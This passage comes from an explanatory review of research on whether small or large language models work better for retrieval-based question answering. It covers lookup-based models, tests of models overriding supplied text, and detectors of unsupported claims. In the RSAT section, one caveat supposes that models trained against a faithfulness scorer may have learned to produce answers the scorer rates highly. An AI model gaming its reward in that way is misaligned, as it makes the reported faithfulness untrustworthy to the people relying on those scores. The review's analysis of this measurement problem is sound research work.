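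The significance tests are also inconclusive. Collado-Montañez and colleagues sorted the models into small, medium and large groups and found no significant difference between medium and large on any of the three scores, which they interpreted as diminishing returns. But the p-value (the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if size made no difference) was 0.062 for language and 0.078 for recall, so by the same reasoning recall would level off too. With about six models in each of the small and large groups, the test could easily miss a real difference.

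The tests of using supplied text are closer to what a retrieval system does, but one of them, MultiRC, seems to have gone wrong. In MultiRC, a model judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a paragraph is right. Three models of different sizes scored exactly 57.2%, as they would if each gave the same answer every time. The largest Qwen2.5 scored 13.8%, which is too far below 50% to be explained by poor reading, so the prompt or the scoring was probably at fault. The Qwen2.5 average on the other four tests rises from 64% at half a billion parameters to 75% at 1.5 billion and 83% at 7 billion, then stays at about 84% up to 32 billion. This suggests that a model of about 7 billion parameters reads short passages nearly as well as a much larger one, but it doesn't support using a much smaller model.

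None of these tests measured errors in a working retrieval system. No retriever chose the passages, and nobody counted unsupported statements in the answers. Every model had also learned facts and language together, so the study shows how the two grow in ordinary models but can't show how removing the facts would affect a model's ability to read.

### Training a model to look facts up

Zhao, Zalouk and others at Cornell University tried to keep facts out of a language model's weights from the start of training. They called their design a "large memory" language model in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), and a "limited memory" language model in the conference version, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2026). Both names are abbreviated to LMLM. Earlier systems also used retrieval during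 training. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) names REALM, RETRO and Atlas, and suggests that they moved some knowledge out of the weights. LMLM goes further by changing what the model is rewarded for learning.

One reason to try this is that a model's weights can store only a limited amount of knowledge. *KARLA* (2026), which trains models to use an existing knowledge base, cites an estimate of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the largest LMLM, with 382 million parameters, could hold roughly 764 million bits, or about 14 bits for each of the 54.6 million facts in its database. Those facts have 16.2 million different values, and identifying one takes up to 24 bits. Common values such as "American" take far fewer, but a model of this size is unlikely to memorise all the rare ones.

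Training and use involve three steps.

1. **Marking the facts.** GPT-4o marked facts in a small set of texts, and a smaller model learned from these examples to mark the rest of a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. Each fact has an entity, a relation and a value. In "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", the entity is Napoleon, the relation is his birth date and the value is the date. The software inserts a lookup just before the date, and stores the fact in a database.
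2. **Hiding the values.** The model learns to predict each token from those before it, but it is not penalised for failing to predict the value that the lookup returns.
3. **Looking up facts while writing.** When the finished model writes the marker for a lookup, it names an entity and a relation. The software finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value, and the model carries on writing. If nothing is close enough, the software inserts "unknown".

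In the second step, Zhao and colleagues minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The switch $m_t$ is 0 for the returned value and the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 everywhere else. The original sentence then gives the date again, and this second copy does count. By then the date is already in the context, so the model can get it right by copying. Training thus rewards asking for the right fact and repeating the result, and there is much less to gain from memorising the fact.

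The legal minimum for parental leave would stay out of the weights only if the marking model caught nearly every mention of it. The format is also narrow, since it fits "Parental leave, length, 18 weeks" well but not a rule that grants 18 weeks after six months of service, except to contractors. Zhao and colleagues limit their method to facts about entities and leave other kinds of knowledge for later work.

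### What the lookup models achieved

Zhao and colleagues asked their models to write short biographies and measured the share of individual statements that a trusted source supported.

| Model | Parameters | Supported statements in biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, same design and training text | 382 million | 14.0% |
| LMLM | 382 million | 31.9% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 40.3% |

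LMLM came close to a Llama model 18 times its size, but it could consult a database while the Llama models wrote from memory. The result shows that lookup can replace a lot of stored knowledge, but not that a small model can beat a large one with the same database. On questions about little-known subjects, LMLM got 50.8% right and Llama 2 got 29.2%. LMLM's biographies scored 31.9%, which means about two thirds of their statements had no support.

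Most of the benefit came from moving the facts that were hardest for an ordinary model to learn out of the model. In a 176-million-parameter version, moving the hardest half raised the biography score from 10.1% to 26.1%, and moving the rest as well raised it only to 30.6%. Following Karpathy's suggestion that a model should keep basic knowledge and look up obscure facts would therefore lose little accuracy here.

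With the database switched off, the 382-million-parameter model's score on biographies fell to 12.8%, slightly below the ordinary model's. Its score on a test of completing factual statements fell from 58.1% to 38.5%, while the ordinary model scored 52.0%. The 38.5% overstates what the model remembers, because it can guess some completions from the wording, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some facts remain in the weights.

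They also report that the method did not reduce language understanding. Their model averaged 37.8% on five tests, compared with 37.7% for the ordinary model. But random guessing gives 30.7%, so the ordinary model had little language skill for the method to damage.

The comparison with ordinary RAG had mixed results. It tested a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters, given four Wikipedia passages per question, against an LMLM of the same design. LMLM scored higher on biographies (23.9% to 20.1%) and on little-known subjects (52.0% to 37.5%). RAG scored higher on completing statements (75.8% to 58.7%), probably because the statements came from Wikipedia and the search could find the original sentences. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was not trained to follow instructions, so a current model would presumably make better use of the passages.

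For a company, the ability to correct stored facts may matter more than these scores. Zhao and colleagues made a model forget a set of fictional authors by deleting their entries, without retraining it or harming its other abilities. A company could remove an outdated leave policy the same way. But training took 1.7 times as much computation, marking the facts took more computation than training an ordinary model, and writing each token took 2.2 times as long.

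### A better lookup, and the errors that remain

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, improved the design by dropping the fixed format of entity and relation. To look up a fact, the model outputs a marker, and the software uses the model's internal state at that point as the search vector. The database returns a short piece of text from a source document. The largest version has 360 million parameters and was trained on 90 billion tokens of web text.

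This version provides better evidence that language skill survives. It averaged 55.1% on the same five tests, while an ordinary model trained on the same text averaged 55.0%, and both scored well above chance. Results were less clear for two pairs of smaller models trained only on Wikipedia. The pair with 135 million parameters tied, but at 360 million the ordinary model scored 1.2 points higher.

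Feldman and colleagues also compared the larger model with RAG. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and SimpleQA is a set of deliberately hard factual questions.

| Test | Ordinary model | Ordinary model with RAG | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM with RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 42.5 | 36.9 | 48.8 |
| Little-known subjects (PopQA) | 18.9 | 33.9 | 50.6 | 51.8 |
| SimpleQA | 1.3 | 15.3 | 21.7 | 27.8 |
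| Completing statements (T-REx) | 50.5 | 86.4 | 54.5 | 86.5 |

The results were mixed again, with each method ahead on two of the four tests. Using both was best on all four, although on T-REx it barely beat RAG alone. The 21.7% on SimpleQA is higher than the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model from 2025, but Claude was answering from memory and the smaller model had a database, so the comparison is little evidence of their general ability.

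In the result most relevant to the debate about extra capability, the model got 45 of 100 questions on little-known subjects wrong. In 32 of these, the lookup returned nothing that contained the expected answer, and in 12 the model never queried the right fact. In only one case did the lookup return the answer and the model fail to use it. So $f$, the chance that a model follows a good context in the previous section's formula, must be close to 1 here.

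The model also relied on bad retrieval results. When it was asked who directed a film called *The Photo*, it received the name of a cinematographer and text about a photography magazine, and it wrote about the magazine. A model that knew more about films might have noticed the mismatch. Removing facts from the weights had left retrieval as the main source of error and the model with less knowledge to catch those errors.

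More frequent lookups help only to a point. When the software forced a lookup before every answer, the model got 101 more of the 1,399 questions about little-known subjects right, but it got 63 wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Its longer answers remained poor, and only 33.3% of the statements in the biographies it wrote were supported.

A bigger database may produce more wrong matches. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), which also retrieves single facts, warns that more entries then compete for each question. Feldman and colleagues saw little sign of this when they expanded their database from 240 million to 2.2 billion entries. Their model became only slightly worse at predicting the text of simple Wikipedia articles, although that is an easier test than picking out one fact to answer a question.

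### Larger models with separate memory

The lookup models are tiny by current standards. Larger projects in 2026 also used a separate memory, but they stored the facts in learned weights rather than in a database that people can read.

The largest of them is Engram, from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model a table of learned vectors for short sequences of tokens, such as the parts of a name. The model looks up a vector directly instead of rebuilding the same information through several layers, and a gate reduces the vector's influence when the vector does not fit the surrounding text. The researchers compared this model with one that had no table but used the same number of parameters and amount of computation.

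Engram gained 3.4 points on the general knowledge test MMLU and 5.0 on hard reasoning problems. Cheng and colleagues explain that the table leaves more of the network free for reasoning. *Lngram* (2026), which uses a related method, reports gains mainly on tests of knowledge and common sense. In smaller experiments with Engram, the best results came from giving the table 20% to 25% of the parameters that are idle for any given token. Giving it much more left too little capacity for reasoning. Separating memory from reasoning therefore has some benefit, but Engram was built to increase a model's knowledge, and nobody could correct a leave policy by editing its table.

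Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, put the memory in a second model. Both models read the same text, and the software blends their predictions for the next token:

$$p_{\text{final}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{memory}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the memory counts. The memory model learns to imitate the results of searching a large collection of text, so the system doesn't need to search when it answers. A 410-million-parameter Pythia model with a 6.9-billion-parameter memory averaged 37.34% on 17 tests, just above the 37.24% of a single 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

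This system is the closest here to a small language model attached to a large store of knowledge, but it performs poorly overall. Even with a larger base model of 6.9 billion parameters, it scored 27% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The small Gemma model that Goedecke mentions scored about 65%. Wei and colleagues also attached memories for biology, law and finance to newer Qwen3 models. These raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average score from 27.9% to 37.9%, while ordinary RAG raised it to 31.6%. However, the base models kept all their own stored knowledge, and a reader cannot trace an answer from such a memory to a document.

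In *MEMO*, Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) add a separate memory to current general models, including ones available only through a paid interface. They train a small model on questions and answers generated from a set of documents, and the general model then queries the small model with questions it generates itself. The general model's weights stay the same, so if it has learned that the legal minimum is 12 weeks, it retains that fact after the company adds a memory model trained on its handbook. None of these projects has removed the facts from a model as capable as current general models, so it is unknown whether such a model would still read as well without them.

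## Do larger models override the text they are given?

Current general-purpose models keep the facts they learned in training, so a help desk model can still answer "12 weeks" when the handbook page in its context gives 18. If larger models make this mistake more often, companies have a good reason to choose smaller ones. Several experiments have found that larger models do, but others have found no effect of size or the opposite effect. The results depend heavily on how the researchers wrote the conflicting text and the question.

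### Changing a fact in the passage

The usual test is to take a question that a model answers correctly, change the answer in the passage it is given, and ask again. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated this in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. In one example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the passage says that the country declared war on Germany in 1917. The software replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan". If the model still answers "Germany" instead of "Taiwan", it is relying on memory rather than the passage.

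They summarise the results as a memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of altered questions for which the model gives the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share for which it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original answer 20 times in 100, the substitute 60 times and something else 20 times, the ratio is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. The ratio excludes the 20 other answers, although they are errors too. In one such error, a model answered "the oiled bird" when the passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco".

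Longpre and colleagues tested four sizes of Google's T5 model, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. On questions from the training set, and on new questions whose answers also appeared there, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest. It was much lower for answers that had not appeared in the training set, at 1.5% compared with 27.1% in one experiment. Much of the memorization in this test therefore came from training on the same set of questions, which a company would not normally do with its help desk model.

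The training also made the models more likely to rely on memory. Each question came with a single retrieved passage, which often lacked the answer. Models trained on worse passages had higher ratios, and training on passages that always contained the answer nearly removed the effect. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, a 2022 follow-up, found that a model trained on many passages at once gave the memorised answer in fewer than 3.6% of cases on one set of questions and 8.5% on another. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

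Some of the altered passages were also in poor English. Human graders rated 84% of a sample as fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. A model may have ignored a few altered passages because they made little sense.

Whether a model should follow an altered passage depends on what it is used for. In web search, it should reject the claim about Taiwan. At a company help desk, the handbook should override what the model learned elsewhere, because the 18 weeks are correct for that company's staff, even if the figure is unusual. How often models follow altered passages is therefore a fair estimate, for the help desk, of how often they would follow a true record that contradicts their memory.

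### Good passages and bad ones

A model that copied everything would score perfectly on the substitution test, so *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested models with both accurate and altered documents. Six models answered 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news and other subjects, first without a document and then with one.

| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Followed a right document when its own answer was wrong | Kept its own wrong answer despite a right document |
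|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 52.9% | 79.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% | 5.7% |

The first two columns of figures are estimates of $g$ and $f$ in the accuracy formula from the case for a more capable model. Claude Opus, the more capable of the two Claude models, rejected more wrong documents than Claude Sonnet and followed correct ones about as often (the two-point difference is within the margin of error). The small Llama model was the least likely to give the answer in a correct document, mostly because it gave answers that matched neither the document nor its memory.

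Models can resist some wrong documents without ignoring right ones because their answers depend on how plausible the document's figure is. The correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for a certain use is 30 mg, but GPT-4o on its own answered 20. It accepted 30 from an accurate document and 45 from an altered one, but kept its answer of 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300. Across the test, models followed a document less often when its claim was further from the truth or when they had been more confident in their first answer.

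If the same pattern holds for parental leave, a model should rarely override a handbook that grants 18 weeks, which is only 1.5 times the legal minimum of 12. It is more likely to override one that grants 52 weeks, although a generous employer might well offer that much.

*M4-RAG* (Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that larger models are harder to mislead with retrieved text, but also harder to correct. The study gave 11 models pictures with multiple-choice questions about food, traditions and other cultural subjects, plus five retrieved passages. Another model graded the passages for relevance. With the least relevant passages, models kept only 40% to 60% of the answers they had got right without retrieval, and the largest models kept the most. With highly relevant passages, models corrected 80% to 90% of their earlier mistakes, and the largest models often corrected the fewest.

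However, the researchers calculated both rates from each model's own right and wrong answers, so the rates for different models cover different questions. Suppose a small model misses 50 questions. The passages settle 40 of these and leave 10 unclear, so the model corrects 80% of its mistakes. A large model misses only 25 questions, including the same 10 unclear ones. It corrects the other 15, or 60%, even though it reads the passages just as well. Guessing distorts the other rate, because more of a small model's right answers are lucky guesses, which a poor passage can easily change. When the researchers supplied a correct description of the picture, the best scores on the two sets of questions came from the largest Gemma and the largest Qwen2.5-VL model, so if large models neglected good evidence, their other strengths made up for it.

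### Small and large models from one family

Comparing two models from the same developer removes some differences unrelated to size. FaithEval, a 2024 test by Ming and others, provides several such pairs. It has 4,992 questions in three groups. Under the scoring described in *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests that includes FaithEval, a model should answer "unknown" if the context lacks the answer, report a conflict if the documents disagree, and follow a context that contradicts common knowledge.

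The third group tests whether a model's memory overrides the text it is given. *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark, notes in its summary of FaithEval that models often reverted to common knowledge in this group. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) reprints the scores, including five pairs.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 66.5% (8 billion) | 60.5% (70 billion) |
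| Llama 3.1 | 68.5% (8 billion) | 55.2% (70 billion) |
| Phi-3 | 75.7% (mini) | 60.8% (medium) |
| Gemma 2 | 55.7% (9 billion) | 55.7% (27 billion) |
| Command R | 69.3% (R) | 73.6% (R+) |

The larger model was less faithful in three pairs, equally faithful in one and more faithful in one. Differences between developers were bigger than the differences within any pair. GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73.9%, which was higher than four of the five smaller models in the table.

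A more recent and more detailed comparison suggests that the form of the text matters more than the size of the model. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models on questions about capitals, official languages, companies, authors and athletes. In the basic version, one false sentence came before the question. For example, the prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. In the other version, a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborated on the false claim. These are the results for Qwen3 models before any training in following instructions.

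| Parameters (billions) | Followed one false sentence | Followed a false passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 89% | 95% |
| 1.7 | 77% | 96% |
| 4 | 61% | 95% |
| 8 | 39% | 97% |
| 14 | 40% | 96% |

When given a single sentence, the larger models followed the text less than half as often as the smallest did, but size made no difference with a full passage. All 31 models followed the text more often with the passage, although the Ministral-3 models trained to follow instructions still did so in only 71% to 76% of their answers.

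A handbook page is more like the full passage, while a database row containing only "parental leave, 18" is closer to the single sentence. Large models might therefore be more likely to override short records than long documents, though Fouilhé and colleagues did not test database records. A clear instruction to use the record would probably make overriding less likely.

Larger models also know more facts, which explains part of the apparent effect of size in the single-sentence results. Without any false text, the smallest of these Qwen3 models recalled 28% of the facts and the largest 64%. A model that never learned who wrote a book cannot override the text with the author's name. Fouilhé and colleagues measured how closely a model's size matched its reliance on memory, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that every larger model relied on memory more than every smaller one.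 The figure was about 0.8 for authors and company founders, which many small models did not know at all, but 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which nearly all models above a billion parameters knew.

The larger Qwen3 models had learned more of these facts and still followed a full passage at least 95% of the time. Supporters of a limited model could reasonably argue for removing the facts, but doing so would raise that rate by at most a few percentage points.

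### The wording of the question

Small changes in the wording of a question can matter more than any difference in model size. Fouilhé and colleagues placed the same false sentence before five versions of the question about capitals. After the usual version, the instruction-trained Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters never rated the remembered capital as more likely than the false one. When completing a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of", it rated the remembered capital as more likely 95% of the time. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the rate rose from 2% to 95%. "Of course" presumably suggests that common knowledge should follow.

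Unrelated text had inconsistent effects. Putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question made a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model follow the false sentence 93% of the time, up from 29%. The same text lowered the rate by 28 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and by 39 for a small Ministral-3. Repeating the false sentence once brought the rate for every Pythia model to between 85% and 97%.

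These tests gave the models plain text to continue, without the chat format normally used with instruction-trained models. Most of the tests compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two capitals as the next words, rather than having it write an answer. The exact percentages may not apply to a help desk, but they show that ranking models on a single wording can be misleading. Either pair of percentages for "Of course" would have looked like a solid finding on its own.

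### Tests on frontier models

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that the strongest models of 2026 were not among the most likely to ignore their context, as they should be if size alone caused the problem. The study used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In the first version, each question followed a false sentence that named, for instance, the wrong director. In the second, the model answered first and then saw the false sentence, presented as a new source that disagreed. Two further versions, run on 100 of the questions, told the model which source to use.

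| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

The figures are the shares of answers that followed the false text. All five models followed the false text when given a typical help desk's instruction to answer only from the document. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini were also the best at ignoring the document when told to. This suggests that they know enough to contradict the text, but follow it because of how they were trained to treat instructions.

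Many of the questions were obscure, and the models got only 40% to 62% of them right without a document, but lack of knowledge does not explain the result for the strongest models. In another version, where the same message also repeated the model's earlier answer, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98% of the time whether that answer had been right or wrong.

Most of the models were more resistant to the false sentence when they answered first, especially on well-known subjects. In that condition, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence for 94.6% of the least popular subjects and 71.0% of the most popular. The experiment did not include searching, but something similar could happen in a system that searches in a loop, where the model writes out some reasoning before its first query. If it writes that parental leave is usually 12 weeks, it might be less likely to follow a handbook page that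 gives a different figure.

Facts that change over time may be a particular problem. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), based on a keynote lecture, reports that context was least likely to change a model's answer when the facts were changeable or disputed, and that this mattered more than the subject's popularity. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring how often people had edited each subject's entry in the database Wikidata. But leave entitlements change, unlike the director of a film, so the keynote's finding is probably the better guide for a handbook. If so, it is a problem for companies, which use retrieval largely to keep up with changing facts.

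*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found more resistance to contradictory text in a frontier model. The researchers first established each of six models' own answers by asking questions in several ways. They then wrote passages that agreed with the answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answered that a boulder from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction gave the gravity of Mars as the cause, and the absurd one described a dance party of tiny aliens.

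Although told to answer only from the passage, all six models did worse when it contradicted what they had learned in training. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, scoring about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on ones that agreed with its training. The other five models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues conclude that larger scale and better instruction training do not solve the problem by themselves.

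Several differences between the two studies could explain why one found almost perfect adherence to the text and the other found a 31-point drop. Jeripity Venkata's false answers were usually of the right type, such as one director in place of another, and the model only had to name someone. Sun and colleagues used much stranger claims, and the model had to write an explanation before choosing among four options. Writing an explanation can lead the model away from an absurd answer. When the task was only to copy the relevant sentence from the passage, contradictions had almost no effect. A handbook rarely contains anything as strange as an alien dance party, so Jeripity Venkata's study is closer to the help desk's situation.

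Sun and colleagues also found that language models can score such tests wrongly. In one case, a passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and the tested model repeated this advice, as the test required. The scoring model, GPT-4o, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. Scoring answers this way would make faithful models look less faithful than they are. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with a human scorer less often than two human scorers agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90, corrected for chance agreement).

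### Compressing text into vectors

The result that most directly favours smaller models comes from a different task. *When Less is More* (2026), from Tsinghua University, Baidu and Xi'an Jiaotong University, examined models that compress text so that long inputs take less computation to process. A compressor model turns the text into a smaller number of vectors, so at fourfold compression a 400-token handbook page becomes 100 vectors. A second model, the decoder, must reproduce the original page from these vectors alone.

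The study trained nine compressors, from 0.6 to 90 billion parameters, each at three compression rates. The main experiments all used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the decoder. The researchers compressed passages containing altered facts and checked whether questions about the reconstructed text still got the altered answer. At fourfold compression, accuracy was 0.84 with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 as compressor and 0.74 with the 32-billion-parameter one.

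The researchers use the term "knowledge overwriting" for errors in which a fact the model learned in training replaces a fact in the source, as when "the white strawberry" comes back as "the red strawberry". They also tested for semantic drift, in which the text keeps its subject but changes its meaning, as when "Alice hit Bob" becomes "Bob hit Alice". A handbook rule that staff must notify managers before taking leave could come back as a rule that managers must notify staff. Accuracy on questions about such relations was 0.83 with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 0.69 with the largest. Drift can occur without a conflicting fact in memory, so knowledge from training cannot fully explain the larger models' errors in compressing text.

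The larger compressors spread information across more dimensions of their vectors and left the decoder less certain of the next word. Both effects were associated with lower accuracy, which suggests that the vectors fitted several plausible versions of the text. Accuracy fell unevenly as size increased. Qwen3 compressors with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters all scored 0.83 on altered facts, and only the largest fell well below that. Among the Llama 3.2 compressors, the score dropped from 0.83 at 3 billion parameters to 0.73 at 11 billion and 0.71 at 90 billion. But Meta built the two larger Llama models to process images as well as text, so they differ from the smaller ones in more than size.

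A model that reads retrieved passages has an easier task because the words stay in its context while it writes. It can copy "18" directly from the handbook page. After compression, the number may be gone, and the decoder then has to fill in something likely. Even the best compressor lost much of what the original text provided. On questions that need several pieces of evidence, the answering model scored 33.3 with the original passages, 24.1 with text from the smallest Qwen3 compressor, and 14.6 with text from the largest. It scored 9.1 without any passages. The scores measure overlap with the words of the right answer.

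The study also varied the size of the compressor while usually keeping the same model to write out the text, so it doesn't measure whether a larger answering model overrides a passage it can read. Its results matter for retrieval systems that compress passages to save money, which would do better with a compressor of moderate size.

### Answers from tables

Experiments on tables suggest the opposite. In *RSAT*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained small models to answer questions about tables step by step and cite the cells that support each step. For example, in the company's leave table, the step "Employee 104 cancelled" should cite the status cell in that employee's row. A separate model estimates the probability that the cited cells support each step, and the faithfulness score is the average of these probabilities.

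The models first learned the format from 900 worked examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for correct answers, valid citations, few citations and a high faithfulness score.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Faithfulness after worked examples | Faithfulness after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.149 | 0.847 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.213 | 0.946 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.234 | 0.977 |
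| Llama 3 | 1 | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 0.269 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 0.288 | 0.972 |

Faithfulness rose with size in both families. The final scores should be treated with some caution because the same scoring model supplied the training reward, and the tested models may have learned to produce answers it rates highly. This problem does not affect the scores after the worked examples, which also rose with size, though by much less. Without the faithfulness reward, the largest Qwen model's final score was only 0.117, so the reward mattered far more than size.

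RSAT did not test knowledge conflicts, because nobody altered the tables to contradict what the models had learned. Its low scores mostly reflect steps that cite the wrong cells or cells that don't support the claim. Larger models apparently make fewer of these mistakes, at least up to 8 billion parameters. This is compatible with the finding that they are more likely to override a short false sentence, since a larger model can be better at connecting a claim to its evidence and also have learned more facts that contradict the evidence. Which effect is stronger will depend on how often a company's records contradict common knowledge. Most entries in a leave table, such as the start date of employee 102's leave, contradict nothing that a model could have learned.

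### What else changes with size

No experiment here isolates the effect of model size, because larger models also learn more facts from the same text. But some comparisons come much closer to isolating it than others.

| Comparison | Main things held constant | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| T5 models | Design, training text and training questions | Stored facts |
| Pythia models | Design, training text and test prompts | Stored facts |
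| Qwen3 before instruction training | Family, reported amount of training text and test prompts | Stored facts |
| FaithEval pairs | Developer and test questions | Stored facts and instruction training |
| Text compressors | Training procedure, main decoder and test questions | For Llama, the ability to process images |
| RSAT | Model family and method | Stored facts, and some training settings above 3 billion parameters |
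| M4-RAG | Model family | Stored facts and the questions behind each rate |
| Tests on models from different companies | Usually the questions | Developer, design, data and training, with size often unpublished |

The Pythia models provide the best-controlled of the recent tests, since all were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Larger Pythia models were not consistently more or less likely to follow the text. Given a single false sentence, the smallest model followed it 71% of the time, the 6.9-billion-parameter model 70% and the 12-billion-parameter model 81%. With a full passage, the figures were 82%, 94% and 92%. These models are weak by current standards, and the largest recalled only 53% of the facts when it was given no false text. Among the Qwen3 models, the tendency to follow the text declines much more steeply with size, perhaps because they were trained on about 120 times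 as much text.

Comparisons of same-size models before and after instruction training, which keep most other things equal, show effects as large as any that researchers have attributed to size. On questions about who wrote a book, instruction training made the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 give its remembered answer 60 percentage points less often, but made the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 give its remembered answer 62 points more often. A company choosing between two models therefore learns little from their sizes about whether they will follow its handbook.

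## Do reasoning models add statements their sources do not support?

A model can follow the handbook and still add claims the handbook does not support. If the help desk answers "18 weeks, six more than the law requires", the 18 weeks matches the handbook, but the comparison with the law is unsupported. A substitution test would check only the 18 weeks. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, might make such additions more often, since every step is a chance to bring in something from outside the record. Several of them score badly on the best-known leaderboard for this kind of error. Other tests rank them differently, largely because some tests count a true addition as an error and others do not.

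### Counting unsupported statements

Suppose the search returns a page that reads "Employees may take 18 weeks of parental leave. Send requests to your manager in writing." The help desk answers, "You can take 18 weeks, six more than the law requires. Apply to your manager in writing." To score the answer, a tester splits it into claims and checks each one against the page.

| Claim | Does the page support it? |
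|---|---|
| Parental leave is 18 weeks | Yes |
| That is six weeks more than the law requires | No |
| Employees apply to their manager in writing | Yes |

The scoring tool RAGAS reports the share of claims that the context supports, which is two out of three here, or 0.67. Other tests fail the whole answer if any part of it lacks support, which is much stricter with long answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, about a third of eight-claim answers will fail.

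Checking by hand is slow, so testers usually use software. One option is a trained detector, a model built only to judge whether one text supports another. These detectors can be small; the open version of Vectara's HHEM has 110 million parameters. The other option is a model judge, a general model such as GPT-4o prompted to look for unsupported statements.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested both kinds on four existing sets of human-annotated summaries. The figures below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad summaries a method catches and the share of good ones it passes. Guessing gives 50%.

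| Method | Average over four sets | Hardest set |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1, whole summary | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| HHEM 2.1, claim by claim | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| MiniCheck detector (7 billion parameters), whole summary | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, claim by claim | 73.0% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o, whole summary, best prompt on average | 77.4% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini, whole summary, best prompt on the hardest set | 75.0% | 68.8% |

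Checking each claim separately raised the detector HHEM's accuracy on the hardest set by 14 points, perhaps because one added word barely changes the score of a whole summary. GPT-4o did better on average with whole summaries, so splitting them into claims does not always help. The hardest set consists of the articles on which earlier detectors had disagreed most. HHEM and GPT-4o were among those detectors, which puts them at a disadvantage on that set.

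Tamber and colleagues then developed FaithJudge, a method that gives the judge other models' summaries of the same article, with people's notes on what was unsupported in each, before it assesses a new summary. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on the hardest set rose to 84.0%. It also rose from 75.1% to 85.1% on a task close to answering from a database, in which a model writes an overview of a business from structured records. But to use the method on its own handbook, a company would first have to pay people to annotate answers about it.

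Even at 84%, FaithJudge makes many errors. On the hardest set, it missed 74 of the 396 summaries that contained unwanted additions or contradictions, and it flagged 27 of the 203 clean ones. A false alarm rate of 13% would obscure most differences between good models. The rate must be lower on ordinary material, since some models score only about 6% on the FaithJudge leaderboard, false alarms included.

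### Vectara's leaderboard

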